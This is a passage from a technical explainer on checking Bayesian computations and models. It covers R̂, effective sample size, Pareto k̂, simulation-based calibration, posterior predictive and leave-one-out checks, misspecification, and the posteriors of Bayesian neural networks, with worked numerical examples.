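Here ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.9, draws two steps apart 0.81, and so on, the correlations sum to 9 and 4,000 draws are equivalent to about 210 independent draws. The sampling error in the posterior mean is then about 7% of the posterior's standard deviation. Stan's guide recommends at least 100 effective draws per chain for final results, or 400 for four chains. Stan also reports a separate ESS for the 5% and 95% points of the posterior, because the ends of an interval are often harder to estimate than its middle.

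The third check is for divergences in Stan's sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The sampler treats the current parameter values as the position of a ball on a landscape where more probable regions are lower. It gives the ball a random push, computes its path in short steps, and proposes the endpoint as the next draw. A divergence occurs when the computed path goes far off course, which can happen where the landscape curves sharply compared with the length of a step. The sampler tends to miss these regions, which biases its estimates. According to Stan's guidance, even a few divergences after warm-up are not safe to ignore if the results have to be completely reliable.

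The draws can still be biased after the divergence warnings are gone. Vehtari (2021), in *Illustration of simple problematic posteriors*, fits a model of summer temperatures in northern Finland that gives each year its own average and estimates how much the averages vary. The smaller this variation is, the closer together the averages must be, so the plausible region narrows like the neck of a funnel. Vehtari shortened the sampler's steps to remove the divergences, but R̂ was still 1.13 and the draws still under-represented the neck. Rewriting the model in terms of standardized deviations from the common average removed the funnel. R̂ fell to 1.00, and the lower end of the 90% interval for the variation fell from 0.07 to 0.03 degrees.

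None of these diagnostics can detect a region that no chain has visited. In another of Vehtari's examples, half the data lie near −5 and half near 5, but the model has a single centre. Each chain settles on one cluster and stays there. The four chains happened to split between the clusters, so R̂ was 1.7 and the ESS was 6, which made the problem obvious. But if each chain is equally likely to settle on either cluster, the probability that all four settle on the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, and every diagnostic then looks fine. (The notebook gives 6%, which is the chance for one particular cluster.) The check is nearly useless when the odds are less even. If only one starting point in 100 leads to a second region, all four chains miss it 96% of the time, and all eight would miss it 92% of the time if eight were run, even if that region holds half the posterior probability.

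When chains disagree, R̂ doesn't show which to believe. In *Challenge of multimodality*, Margossian, Gelman and Vehtari (2020) ran eight chains to estimate a star's pull on a planet from the planet's simulated positions. The true value was 1, but the average over all the draws was about 4, and R̂ was 3.15. The chains had stayed near their starting points, several in regions with negligible posterior probability. Only the chains near 1 could reproduce the planet's orbit. Adding chains makes this kind of problem easier to notice, but the share of chains in a region depends on the starting points, so it is a poor estimate of the region's probability.

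A blog post about the revised diagnostic, *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die* (2019), compares R̂ to the fuel light in a car. A driver should get petrol when the light is on, but should still check the gauge and the distance driven when it's off. Similarly, the current advice from Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2026) in *Bayesian Workflow* is a flexible framework rather than a checklist. In the notebooks that accompany the book, the response to a warning is to plot the posterior and simplify or rewrite the model before changing the sampler's settings.

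### Checks on fitted approximations

Sampling can be too slow for large models. Variational inference instead searches a family of simple distributions for the one, q, that is closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It penalizes q heavily for covering places where p is very low but only lightly for leaving out places where p is high, so the best fit tends to be too narrow.

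Mean-field variational inference, the simplest version, treats all parameters as independent. Suppose the posterior for two parameters is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Once one parameter is fixed, the other has a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the best mean-field fit gives each parameter this smaller variance. The fitted standard deviation is 0.44 instead of 1, so the 95% interval extends only 0.85 true standard deviations to either side and contains the true value about 61% of the time.

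The optimization has worked perfectly here, so checking that it converged won't reveal the error. The final value of the quantity it maximizes is no help either, because that value includes an unknown constant. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, propose a check called Pareto k-hat (k̂) that works as follows:

1. Take S draws from the fitted distribution q.
2. For each draw, divide the prior times the likelihood by the density of q. If q matches the posterior, all these ratios are equal. If q is too narrow, a few draws near its edge have enormous ratios.
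3. Take the largest ratios, usually 3√S of them, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values.
4. Read off the curve's shape parameter, k̂. A higher k̂ means that a few draws dominate.

Yao and colleagues consider the fit close enough to the posterior when the value is below 0.5, and imperfect but still useful when it is between 0.5 and 0.7. In both cases they recommend correcting the fit by smoothing the largest ratios and then weighting each draw by its ratio. Above 0.7 they advise against relying on the fit. For samples smaller than about 2,000 draws, *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) gives a stricter limit than 0.7. This limit is 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of draws, which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 100.

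In the two-parameter example, the theoretical value of k equals the correlation. The average of the ratio raised to a power α is finite only if α is below 1/0.9, and k is the inverse of that limit, so k = 0.9 and the check should catch the bad fit. With a correlation just under 0.7, though, the fit passes the check, and its uncorrected 95% interval contains the true value only about 84% of the time. Weighting the draws would largely fix this, but someone who sees a k̂ below 0.7 and relies on the original intervals will still be overconfident.

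Experiments also show that a low k̂ does not guarantee an accurate approximation. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) reports one fit with a k̂ of 0.40 that was less accurate than another with 0.55, and a second example in which k̂ missed a poor approximation. Its workflow uses k̂ only to decide whether weighting the draws is safe. k̂ may also be irrelevant when someone needs only a best estimate. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), a study of exploding stars, k̂ showed no apparent relation to the errors in the estimated distances. Every draw comes from q, so a separate region that q leaves out contributes no draws and no large ratios, and k̂ misses it just as R̂ would.

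### Simulation-based calibration

A more demanding test is to run the program on problems with known answers. Simulation-based calibration, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced in its present form, uses the model itself to generate those problems:

1. Draw a parameter value θ̃ from the prior. This is the true value for this round.
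2. Simulate a dataset y from the model, using θ̃.
3. Run the program on y to get L draws from what should be the posterior.
4. Count how many of the L draws are below θ̃. This count is the rank of the true value, from 0 to L.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from noise. The reason is that there are two ways to write the probability of a simulated pair:

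π(θ̃) × π(y | θ̃) = π(y) × π(θ̃ | y)

The left side describes the simulation, which draws the parameter first and then the data. The right side describes the same pairs as if someone had drawn the data first and then drawn θ̃ from the correct posterior for that data. So, for any given dataset, the true value is a draw from the correct posterior. If the program's L independent draws also come from that posterior, all L + 1 values are interchangeable, and the true value has probability 1/(L + 1) of taking each rank.

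Repeating the check matters because a single round is weak evidence. A correct 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, and a program whose intervals are far too wide would easily pass a single round.

Suppose the posterior is bell-shaped and the program reports a standard deviation half the correct size. The reported 5% and 95% points should be 1.645 correct standard deviations from the centre, but they are only 0.82 away, so the true value falls outside them about 41% of the time. In 1,000 rounds, about 410 ranks land in the outer tenth of the range, where a correct program would put about 100. The histogram is therefore ∪-shaped when the posteriors are too narrow. If they are too wide, the ranks pile up in the middle, and if they are too high or too low, the histogram leans to one side. Correlated draws from a sampler also produce peaks at the ends, so Talts and colleagues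 thin each chain to roughly independent draws before ranking.

The test works on any method that can produce posterior draws. Talts and colleagues applied it to a linear regression and found that Stan's variational method badly misestimated the slope, even though the model is so simple. They also tested INLA, a fast approximation, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. After 1,000 rounds the histogram looked fine, but a plot of cumulative ranks showed slightly too many low ranks. They judged the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country such as Australia, where prevalence is about 0.1% and most of the survey counts would be zero. The main drawback of the test is computing time, since the program has to run hundreds or thousands of times before anyone looks at the real data.

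The usual form of the test cannot detect one serious bug, where the program ignores the data and returns draws from the prior. The true value also comes from the prior, so there are again L + 1 interchangeable values and the histogram is flat, just as it is when the posterior is correct.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by ranking a test quantity f(θ, y) that depends on the data as well as the parameter, computed for the true value and for each draw. The likelihood of the data is a good choice because the true value generated the data, so it tends to fit them better than a random draw from the prior does. For example, if the prior and the error in a single reading are bell curves of equal width, the true value fits the reading better than a prior draw about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a draw from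 the correct posterior. If the computation has returned the prior, ranks based on the likelihood are therefore skewed strongly towards the high end.

In Modrák and colleagues' experiments, the program had to estimate two correlated averages from three observations. When it returned the prior instead of the posterior, the parameters' ranks were uniform overall, but the likelihood's ranks revealed the error within a handful of simulations. The parameters' ranks were far from uniform for datasets with high averages and equally far in the opposite direction for datasets with low ones, so the two errors cancelled. When the program ignored only one of the three observations, the error took about 20 simulations to detect. The likelihood's ranks also revealed the error when the program got each parameter's own distribution right but lost the correlation between them, while the parameters' ranks did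 not.

Modrák and colleagues prove that for any wrong posterior, some test quantity would reveal the error. But their proof uses the ratio of the correct posterior to the program's, and anyone who could compute that wouldn't need the test. Small errors also remain hard to find. When the program ignored one of 20 observations, the discrepancy in the overall likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. Testing the likelihood of the ignored observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly, but a tester would have to think to check it.

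### Checking neural networks that approximate posteriors

In amortized inference, developers train a neural network on many simulated pairs of parameters and data, and the network then returns an approximate posterior for a new dataset almost instantly. A psychologist can analyse thousands of participants this way without running a sampler for each. Each extra round of simulation-based calibration takes a fraction of a second, but the result is an average over simulated datasets, so the network can pass and still be wrong for the dataset being analysed.

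*A crisis in simulation-based inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2022) benchmarked the main neural methods and older ones that also learn from simulations. Every algorithm tested could produce overconfident posteriors, but using an ensemble reduced the overconfidence.

Later work has tried to correct the networks or to check them one dataset at a time. Li and colleagues list methods that reweight a network's draws, change its training objective or adjust its output afterwards. They also describe two tests for individual datasets. One repeats simulation-based calibration around the posterior for the observed data, and the other trains a classifier to distinguish the network's draws from correct ones. Both take much more computation than a simple screen, and the second depends on how well the classifier works.

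Li and colleagues' own workflow chains cheaper checks and moves to a slower method when one fails. Before any real data come in, the network has to pass simulation-based calibration. They rank the individual parameters by default, so they add a check that its estimates track the true values, which a network that returned the prior would fail. Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps:

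1. The workflow reduces the dataset to a few summary numbers and measures how far they lie from those of the training simulations. If the distance is within the range of the closest 95% of the simulations, it accepts the network's posterior.
2. Otherwise it weights the network's draws as in the k̂ check and accepts the result if k̂ is at most 0.7.
3. If that fails too, it runs 2,048 short MCMC chains that start from the network's draws, and accepts them if a version of R̂ for short chains is below 1.01.

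They tried it on four problems. The first used simulated data on extreme values, which they deliberately drew from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training. The second was a simulated regression with yes-or-no outcomes. The other two used real data from mice in perception experiments and from people taking an online association test.

| | Extreme values | Yes-or-no regression | Mouse perception | Human decisions |
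|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8,526 | 15,000 |
| Accepted from the network | 523 | 9,519 | 7,213 | 13,498 |
| Accepted after weighting | 357 | 425 | 1,215 | 827 |
| Accepted from MCMC | 87 | 56 | 69 | 554 |
| Unresolved | 33 | 0 | 29 | 121 |
| Total time, minutes | 15 | 5 | 37 | 659 |
| Estimated time with MCMC throughout, minutes | 85 | 688 | 2,217 | 11,594 |

The job took about half a day instead of ten days, and left only 183 of 34,526 datasets to check by hand. Li and colleagues compared samples of the accepted posteriors with careful MCMC runs, and most were close.

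The weak point is the first step, which accepted 89% of the datasets. It measures whether a dataset looks unusual, which is only indirectly related to whether the network's posterior is right. In the regression problem, where all the test data came from the same source as the training data, it rejected about 5% of the datasets, as designed, although their posteriors appeared to be good. Li and colleagues also found some ordinary-looking datasets with poor posteriors. They recommend sending every dataset through the second step when accuracy matters, which would sacrifice some speed.

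They also expect a poorly trained network to produce posteriors that are too wide, because the usual training objective penalizes leaving out plausible values. That would be the safer error, but it can't be relied on, because Hermans and colleagues found overconfident posteriors.

### What a correct posterior assumes

All of these checks compare a program's output with the posterior that the chosen model implies. The *Simulation-Based Calibration* chapter of Stan's documentation notes that Bayesian inference is calibrated by construction if the data come from the model. Simulation-based calibration meets this condition by simulating data from the model. Real data may not come from the model, and Talts and colleagues say their method can't show whether a model is rich enough to capture the truth. They recommend separately checking the model's predictions against real data.

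Even when the noise model is right and the posterior is computed correctly, its intervals can be unreliable if the prior doesn't suit the case. Suppose the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a single reading has an error with the same standard deviation. Averaged over true values drawn from that prior, the 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time. But if the true value is 3, the interval contains it only about 40% of the time.

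Computational trouble can occasionally point to a bad model. Stan's guide suggests running the program on simulated data, and if the warnings disappear, the model may be a poor fit for the real data. A run without warnings, however, is not evidence that the model fits well. In the worn ruler example, where every reading is 10 mm too long, the computation would pass all of these checks. The posterior is a simple bell curve that any sampler handles easily, so R̂ would be 1.00. A fitted bell curve would match it almost exactly, so k̂ would be low. Simulation-based calibration would give a flat histogram, because the readings would be simulated from the model, which assumes that the ruler's errors average to zero.

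## Checking whether the model fits the data

When a model is misspecified, even a correctly computed posterior can put nearly all its probability on a wrong hypothesis because that hypothesis fits the data less badly than the others.

### What a posterior does when every hypothesis is wrong

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the model allows only two possibilities, 50% and 80%. With 60 heads in 100 flips, the odds favour 50% by about 4,700 to 1. The posterior gives a wrong value 99.98% probability, and another 100 flips like these would square the odds.

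The measure of closeness is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but here the average is over data from the true process, p₀:

K(θ) = E₀[ log( p₀(y) / p_θ(y) ) ]

For the coin, K is 0.020 for the 50% hypothesis and 0.105 for the 80% hypothesis. The expected log odds equal the difference between these values times the number of flips, so certainty grows exponentially with the number of flips.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses. If a single hypothesis θ* has the smallest K, the posterior typically piles up on it. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, set out conditions for this:

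- The observations are independent draws from the same process.
- One hypothesis is strictly closer to that process than the others.
- The prior gives some probability to hypotheses whose K is arbitrarily close to the minimum.

These conditions are enough for the coin, but Ramamoorthi and colleagues give examples with richer sets of hypotheses where the conditions are insufficient, and they add further assumptions about those sets.

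If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose the coin is fair but the model allows only a 40% or 60% chance of heads. Every small surplus of heads or tails shifts the odds, so the posterior doesn't split evenly between the two. After 10,000 flips, there is a 91% chance that one of them has more than 99% of the probability, and further flips can change which one.

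The width of the posterior can also be wrong, even when its centre is right. With a lot of data, the posterior for one parameter is close to a bell curve with variance 1/(nV), where n is the number of observations and V is the curvature of K at θ*. But the best estimate varies between datasets with variance J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at θ*. If the model is correct, J = V and the two variances agree. If the model is wrong, a 95% interval can contain θ* far more or far less than 95% of the time, as Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. In their example, the model assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is really 2, the 95% interval for the average contains the true value only 67% of the time, however much data there is.

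### Simulating data from the prior

A Bayesian model can usually generate fake data, which a statistician can use to check its assumptions. In a prior predictive check, the statistician draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset, repeats this many times, and compares the results with what people already know about the subject. The model fails the check if the simulations are often absurd.

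In the 2020 paper "Bayesian Workflow", Gelman and colleagues simulate datasets from the priors of a logistic regression, which adds up a coefficient for each feature a case has and converts the total to a probability. Each coefficient has a bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 1, which looks harmless. The share of "yes" outcomes varies widely between datasets when the model has two yes-or-no features, but it is usually close to 0% or 100% when the model has 15.

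This happens because the total varies more as it includes more coefficients. If we ignore any baseline term, a case with two features gets a probability below 10% or above 90% in about 12% of draws from the prior. For a case with 15 features, the figure is 57%, which few people would choose on purpose.

Once real data arrive, the statistician can compare them with the same simulations. If the data would be very unusual under the prior, the prior and the data are in conflict. In the earlier example, the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in the single reading also has a standard deviation of 1. Readings simulated from this prior have a standard deviation of 1.41, so a check at the 5% level flags any reading beyond ±2.77. When the true value is 3, as in the example, the check flags the reading 59% of the time.

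In the other 41% of cases, the check finds no conflict and the 95% interval always misses the true value of 3, because it contains 3 only if the reading is at least 3.23. With 25 readings, the check would almost always flag the conflict, but the data would already mostly outweigh the prior, and the interval would contain the true value about 91% of the time.

### Simulating data from the posterior

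A posterior predictive check asks whether the fitted model can reproduce the data it was fitted to. The statistician draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a dataset of the same size, and repeats this many times. A plot may be enough to show a difference. For a numerical check, the statistician chooses a summary T, such as the largest value, and computes

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y )

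where y is the real dataset and y_rep a simulated one. A p near 0 or 1 means that the simulations almost never resemble the real data in this respect.

Whether a check detects a bad fit depends on the choice of T. The earlier half-and-half mix of readings from a worn ruler and a good one forms two clusters 10 mm apart. A model that fits a single bell curve to them will match their average and their standard deviation of about 5.1 mm, so a check that uses either as T will pass. A check that uses the share of readings within 2 mm of the average will fail, because that share is about 30% for the simulated readings and about one in 700 for the real ones.

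Gelman and colleagues say there is no general way to choose the checks, or to decide when a failed check calls for a change to the model. They recommend choosing checks that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the most important questions. They also suggest comparing subgroups that the model doesn't include.

### Predicting each observation from the others

Leave-one-out checks test the model on data it has not seen. For each observation y_i, the statistician fits the model to all the others and finds where y_i falls in the resulting prediction:

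u_i = P( y_rep,i ≤ y_i | all data except y_i )

This number is the probability integral transform, or PIT. For continuous data and a well-calibrated model, the PIT values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. Uneven values mean the same thing as uneven ranks in simulation-based calibration, except that the data here are real. For example, a pile-up in the middle means the predictions are too wide.

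Refitting the model for every observation is slow, so software usually reweights draws from the full posterior instead. The k̂ diagnostic shows whether this shortcut is reliable.

A model can produce uniformly distributed PIT values without being useful. For example, a model that ignored every input and always predicted the overall distribution of outcomes would produce them.

### Choosing a plot

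A plot can hide a model's poor fit. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) treat a plot as a model of the data that can also fit badly. In one example, a fifth of the values in bell-curve data have been replaced with exactly 1, as can happen when software fills in missing values. A smoothed density curve shows the resulting spike as a gentle bump. They propose that software automatically test whether a plot represents the data, using the probability integral transform (PIT) values of the data under the plotted curve. They also suggest watching for any single value that makes up more than 2% of the sample.

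| Type of data | Recommended plot |
|---|---|
| Continuous and smooth | Density curve, corrected for any upper or lower limit |
| Continuous with jumps or spikes | Quantile dot plot, in which each of 100 dots stands for 1% of the data |
| Counts | Rootogram, which compares how often each count occurs with the range the model predicts |
| Yes-or-no or unordered categories | Calibration curve for each category |
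| Ordered categories | Calibration curve for the probability of being at or below each level |

Each calibration curve is the non-decreasing curve that best fits observed frequency against predicted probability, so nobody has to choose bins.

Säilynoja and colleagues consider bar charts almost always useless for checking yes-or-no predictions, because even a one-parameter model can match the overall share of "yes" outcomes perfectly. In a three-category example, the bar chart looked fine even though the model confused two categories and was overconfident about both. They warn that the plots they recommend can also miss problems.

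### A worked case: counting roaches

*Roaches cross-validation model checking and comparison* (Vehtari, 2017), a case study in the 2026 book by Gelman and colleagues, applies several of these checks, and several of them miss something. It analyses the number of roaches caught in traps in 262 apartments, some of which had received a pest-control treatment. The models predict each count from the number of roaches before treatment, whether the apartment was treated, and whether the building was only for elderly residents.

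The first model used a Poisson distribution, which forced the variance of a count to equal its mean. All three effects were clearly different from zero, with narrow intervals. But a posterior predictive check showed that the real counts varied far more than the simulated ones.

Vehtari also scored each model by summing the log probabilities it gave to each apartment's count when fitted without that apartment. The Poisson model scored −5,477.7, or a typical probability of about one in a billion per apartment. A negative binomial model, which has an extra parameter for the spread, scored −882.0, or about one in 29. Under this model, the estimated treatment effect was much closer to zero, and the effect of living in a building for the elderly could have been positive or negative.

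Another version kept the Poisson distribution but added a parameter for each apartment. Its simulated counts seemed to match the real ones perfectly, because each parameter could adapt to its apartment's count. PIT values computed without holding out any data were bunched near 0.5, which is typical of such a flexible model.

The leave-one-out shortcut failed for this model as well, with k̂ above 0.7 for 202 of the 262 apartments. Anyone who ignored that warning would have concluded that the model outperformed the negative binomial by 274.8 points (standard error 18.5). Vehtari then refitted the model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the apartments each time, and the advantage shrank to 1.4 points (standard error 6.8).

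The negative binomial model passed the rootogram and the leave-one-out PIT check, but Vehtari found a flaw by looking separately at the zeros, since 64% of the apartments had no roaches in their traps. The calibration curve for whether an apartment had any roaches strayed outside the expected range. Adding a component for extra zeros raised the score by 22.9 (standard error 6.9), to −859.1. The Poisson model's estimate of the treatment effect was overconfident, but the negative binomial models with and without this component gave similar estimates, so this flaw would probably not have changed a decision.

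Last, Vehtari tested how much the conclusion depended on the prior. He used power-scaling, which takes less computation than the direct method of refitting the model with other priors. Power-scaling raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, making it a little stronger or weaker, and measures how far the posterior moves. For the ratio of expected roaches with and without treatment, the sensitivity was 0.04 to the prior and 0.14 to the likelihood. Vehtari interprets this as no prior sensitivity and informative data.

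If a conclusion changes with the prior, the data haven't settled it. In a toxicology example from Gelman and colleagues, the estimated share of a toxin that the body metabolizes depended strongly on the model's other parameters at one exposure level but hardly at all at the other. A conclusion that doesn't change with the prior can still be wrong. Ten thousand readings from a worn ruler that is off by 10 mm would outweigh almost any prior, but the estimate would still be off by 10 mm.

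### A failure that passes every check

Suppose a laboratory takes 100 measurements of a quantity μ in one session. Each measurement is

y_i = μ + b + e_i

where e_i is separate noise with variance 0.9, and b is an offset that all 100 share, such as the effect of the room's temperature that day. The offset varies between sessions with variance 0.1, and nobody knows it exists. A model of independent errors has no b. It estimates the noise variance from the data as about 0.9 and reports a 95% interval of ±0.19 around the average.

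The average is much less certain than that. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the variance of the separate noise to 0.009 but doesn't reduce the offset's variance of 0.1, so the average has a standard deviation of √0.109, or 0.33. The interval therefore contains μ only about 43% of the time. With 10,000 measurements in the session, this would drop to about 5%, because the interval would be narrower while the offset's variance stayed at 0.1.

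None of the checks described so far would find the problem. The shared offset b cancels out of the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and their average, so they look exactly like independent noise with variance 0.9. Data simulated from the posterior have the same average and spread as the real data. Leaving out one measurement doesn't help, because the other 99 have the same offset and predict it well. With a wide prior on μ, the prior doesn't conflict with the data, and the posterior isn't sensitive to the prior.

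A second session can expose the problem, because it has a different offset. Under the model, the difference between two sessions' averages should have a standard deviation of 0.13, but it is actually 0.47. A test at the 5% level would detect the discrepancy about 57% of the time with two sessions and about 94% with five. Someone still has to compare the sessions, though, because two sessions typically differ by only about half the standard deviation of the noise, and a histogram of all 200 measurements would look like one ordinary bell curve.

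The usual remedy for a suspected offset is to add it to the model as a nuisance parameter, one that affects the data but isn't of interest in itself. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) describes this as a way to absorb errors in a model, but notes that some errors are hard to represent this way or would need many parameters.

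In this example, adding b with the right prior variance widens the interval to ±0.65 and restores 95% coverage. But a single session contains no information about how large offsets tend to be, so the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the prior for b. A sensitivity check would reveal that dependence, but only if someone had already included b in the model.

### Using the same data twice

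Posterior predictive checks use the same data to fit the model and to test it, so they are too lenient. A model whose average can be freely adjusted to fit the data will simulate data with the right average, so a check on the average can hardly fail. If the model is flexible enough, the same is true of most other features of the data. Gelman and colleagues warn that "a wrong model will pass the check silently" if it overfits the observed values.

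This bias makes a failed check more convincing. The Poisson model had already been fitted to the roach counts and still couldn't reproduce them, and Vehtari says that no further check was necessary. Statisticians can also address the bias by leaving data out, which exposes overfitting to individual observations, as it did for the model with a parameter for each apartment. When observations share something, as in the laboratory, the statistician has to leave out whole groups, which requires data from more than one group. The statistician usually has to refit the model for each group, because the reweighting shortcut works much less well when many observations are left out at once.

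The data also get used twice when a statistician changes a model because it failed a check. With different data, the first model might have passed, and the final posterior doesn't account for this. Gelman and colleagues describe a case from their forecast of the 2020 US presidential election. At one point, their model gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote, which seemed too high. They looked for a reason and found bugs and other weaknesses. The revised figure was 98%. They acknowledge that without such implausible predictions they might never have gone back to check, and that this makes it harder to interpret the final probabilities in a fully Bayesian way.

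In their defence, they say they don't search through many models for the best fit, but use each failure to build a larger model that includes more information. They argue that a model that has survived severe tests is often more trustworthy than one fixed in advance and never tested. This is a good reason to check models, but it doesn't make passing a check stronger evidence. People who knew about elections noticed the bugs because 99% looked wrong to them. A similar bug that produced a plausible figure might have gone unnoticed.

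### New data from changed conditions

When conditions change, the statistician can compare new data with the old model's predictions. This avoids using the same data to both fit and check the model. Such comparisons also show that many models are too simple. Gelman and colleagues modelled professional golfers' success rates at different distances using one parameter for how accurately they aim. The model fitted the first dataset, but a larger one required a second parameter for how well golfers control the distance of a shot. The final model also had an error term with no golfing interpretation, and its predictions were within half a percentage point of the actual success rate at most distances.

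Checks on the original data give much less warning. Leave-one-out checks estimate how well a model predicts new cases only if the inputs stay similar to those it already has. A model can therefore have perfectly even probability integral transform (PIT) values on the original data and still fail as soon as conditions change.

Comparison with new data also works only for quantities that the model predicts. A regression model usually predicts the outcome for a given input, not the inputs themselves. The same is true of a classifier that predicts disease from a retinal scan. At a new clinic, someone could compare its predictions with the patients' diagnoses, but diagnoses are often late or missing. The scans would be available immediately, but the classifier doesn't predict what scans should look like.

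A model that also predicted the scans could be checked without any diagnoses. Someone who compared the sharpness of real and simulated scans would notice that the clinic's old camera takes blurry pictures. If the camera also leaves a streak that looks like disease, they would miss it unless they also compared something the streak changes.

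## Applying the Bayesian checks to neural networks

A Bayesian neural network is a Bayesian model whose parameters are the network's weights, so the checks that statisticians run on smaller models should in principle work on it too. The prior is usually an independent bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give a posterior p(w | D), where w is a complete setting of the weights. To predict the answer y for an input x, the network averages over that posterior:

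p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) × p(w | D) dw

In practice, a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of a limited number of weight settings drawn from the posterior. Ordinary training keeps a single setting. With a penalty on large weights, it approximately finds the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting, which has the highest posterior density. A MAP network also outputs probabilities, but they don't include uncertainty about the weights.

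### Why the checks transfer badly

Many different weight settings make identical predictions. In a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Every good setting therefore has 50! equivalent versions, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, and two sampling chains will almost certainly end up at different ones. R̂ for a single weight then compares unrelated connections, so it can be high even if both chains give the same predictions.

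The k̂ check can flag a fitted approximation even when its interval for every weight is nearly right. Suppose a fit gives each of a million independent weights a standard deviation that is 1% too small. These mismatches multiply, so the ratio of posterior to fit for one draw can easily be a million times the ratio for another. A few draws then dominate, which makes k̂ high.

It is also hard to tell what a prior on weights implies about a network's answers. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) notes that people commonly give every weight a prior standard deviation of 1, whatever the size of the network. When the data are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, a network with four hidden layers of 50 neurons then has an output with a prior standard deviation of about 1,000, because each layer adds up 50 random terms,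 which multiplies the spread by about five. A prior predictive check reveals this with little computation, and dividing each weight's prior variance by the number of inputs to its layer fixes it.

Posterior predictive checks on the training data are too easy to pass, since a large network can reproduce almost any set of training labels. Simulation-based calibration takes too much computation because it requires refitting the network hundreds or thousands of times. One accurate fit to a standard image dataset took as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 passes for ordinary training.

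### A very long sampling run

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced that fit for *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. They wanted to find out how an accurately computed posterior behaves, however much computation it took. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their main image test used a 20-layer network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each draw took about 70,000 steps and roughly an hour. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 draws of each and kept the next 240.

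They computed R̂ for the weights and for the probabilities the network gave to test examples. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and about 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Most weights also had a low R̂, but some had a very large one, so the chains were clearly sampling different regions of weight space.

This is good evidence that the chains agreed on most predictions, but the researchers used the old R̂ limit of 1.1 and the classical formula, which doesn't split chains in half. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) gives an example where the classical R̂ is 1 while the split version is 1.56. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues also acknowledge that the chains could have missed a region that holds most of the posterior probability.

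They then compared HMC with methods that need less computation, using ordinary test images and CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as noise and blur at five intensities. The last column of the table shows how often each method gave the same answer as HMC. HMC's own entry compares one of its chains with the other two.

| | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Agreement with HMC, ordinary images |
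|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| SGLD, a cheaper sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

HMC was the most accurate method on ordinary images and the least accurate on corrupted ones. It also gave the correct answers the highest average log probability on ordinary images, but at the highest corruption intensity its average was slightly worse than the single network's. Agreement between the HMC chains fell from 94% to 86% on the corrupted images. An overseer could have measured that 8-point fall without labels, but it would have understated the fall in accuracy, which was 19 points.

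Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that when Bayesian methods that need little compute do well on corrupted images, this may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly. Researchers had often tested these methods on such images and credited the good results to Bayesian averaging.

### The dead-pixel lemma

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why accurate inference can do so badly in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Their most striking example is pixelation, which makes a photograph blocky but leaves it recognizable. At the highest intensity, the HMC posterior classified 44% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for a single MAP network. On ordinary test images, the posterior was more than 5 percentage points better.

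The explanation is easiest to see with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the edge are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Each neuron j in the first layer computes

z_j = φ( Σ x_i × w_ij + b_j )

where x_i is the value of pixel i, w_ij is its weight, b_j is a constant and φ is the activation function. If x_i is always zero in training, the product x_i × w_ij is always zero too, whatever the weight. The weight therefore affects no prediction on the training data, and the likelihood depends only on the other weights, w₋:

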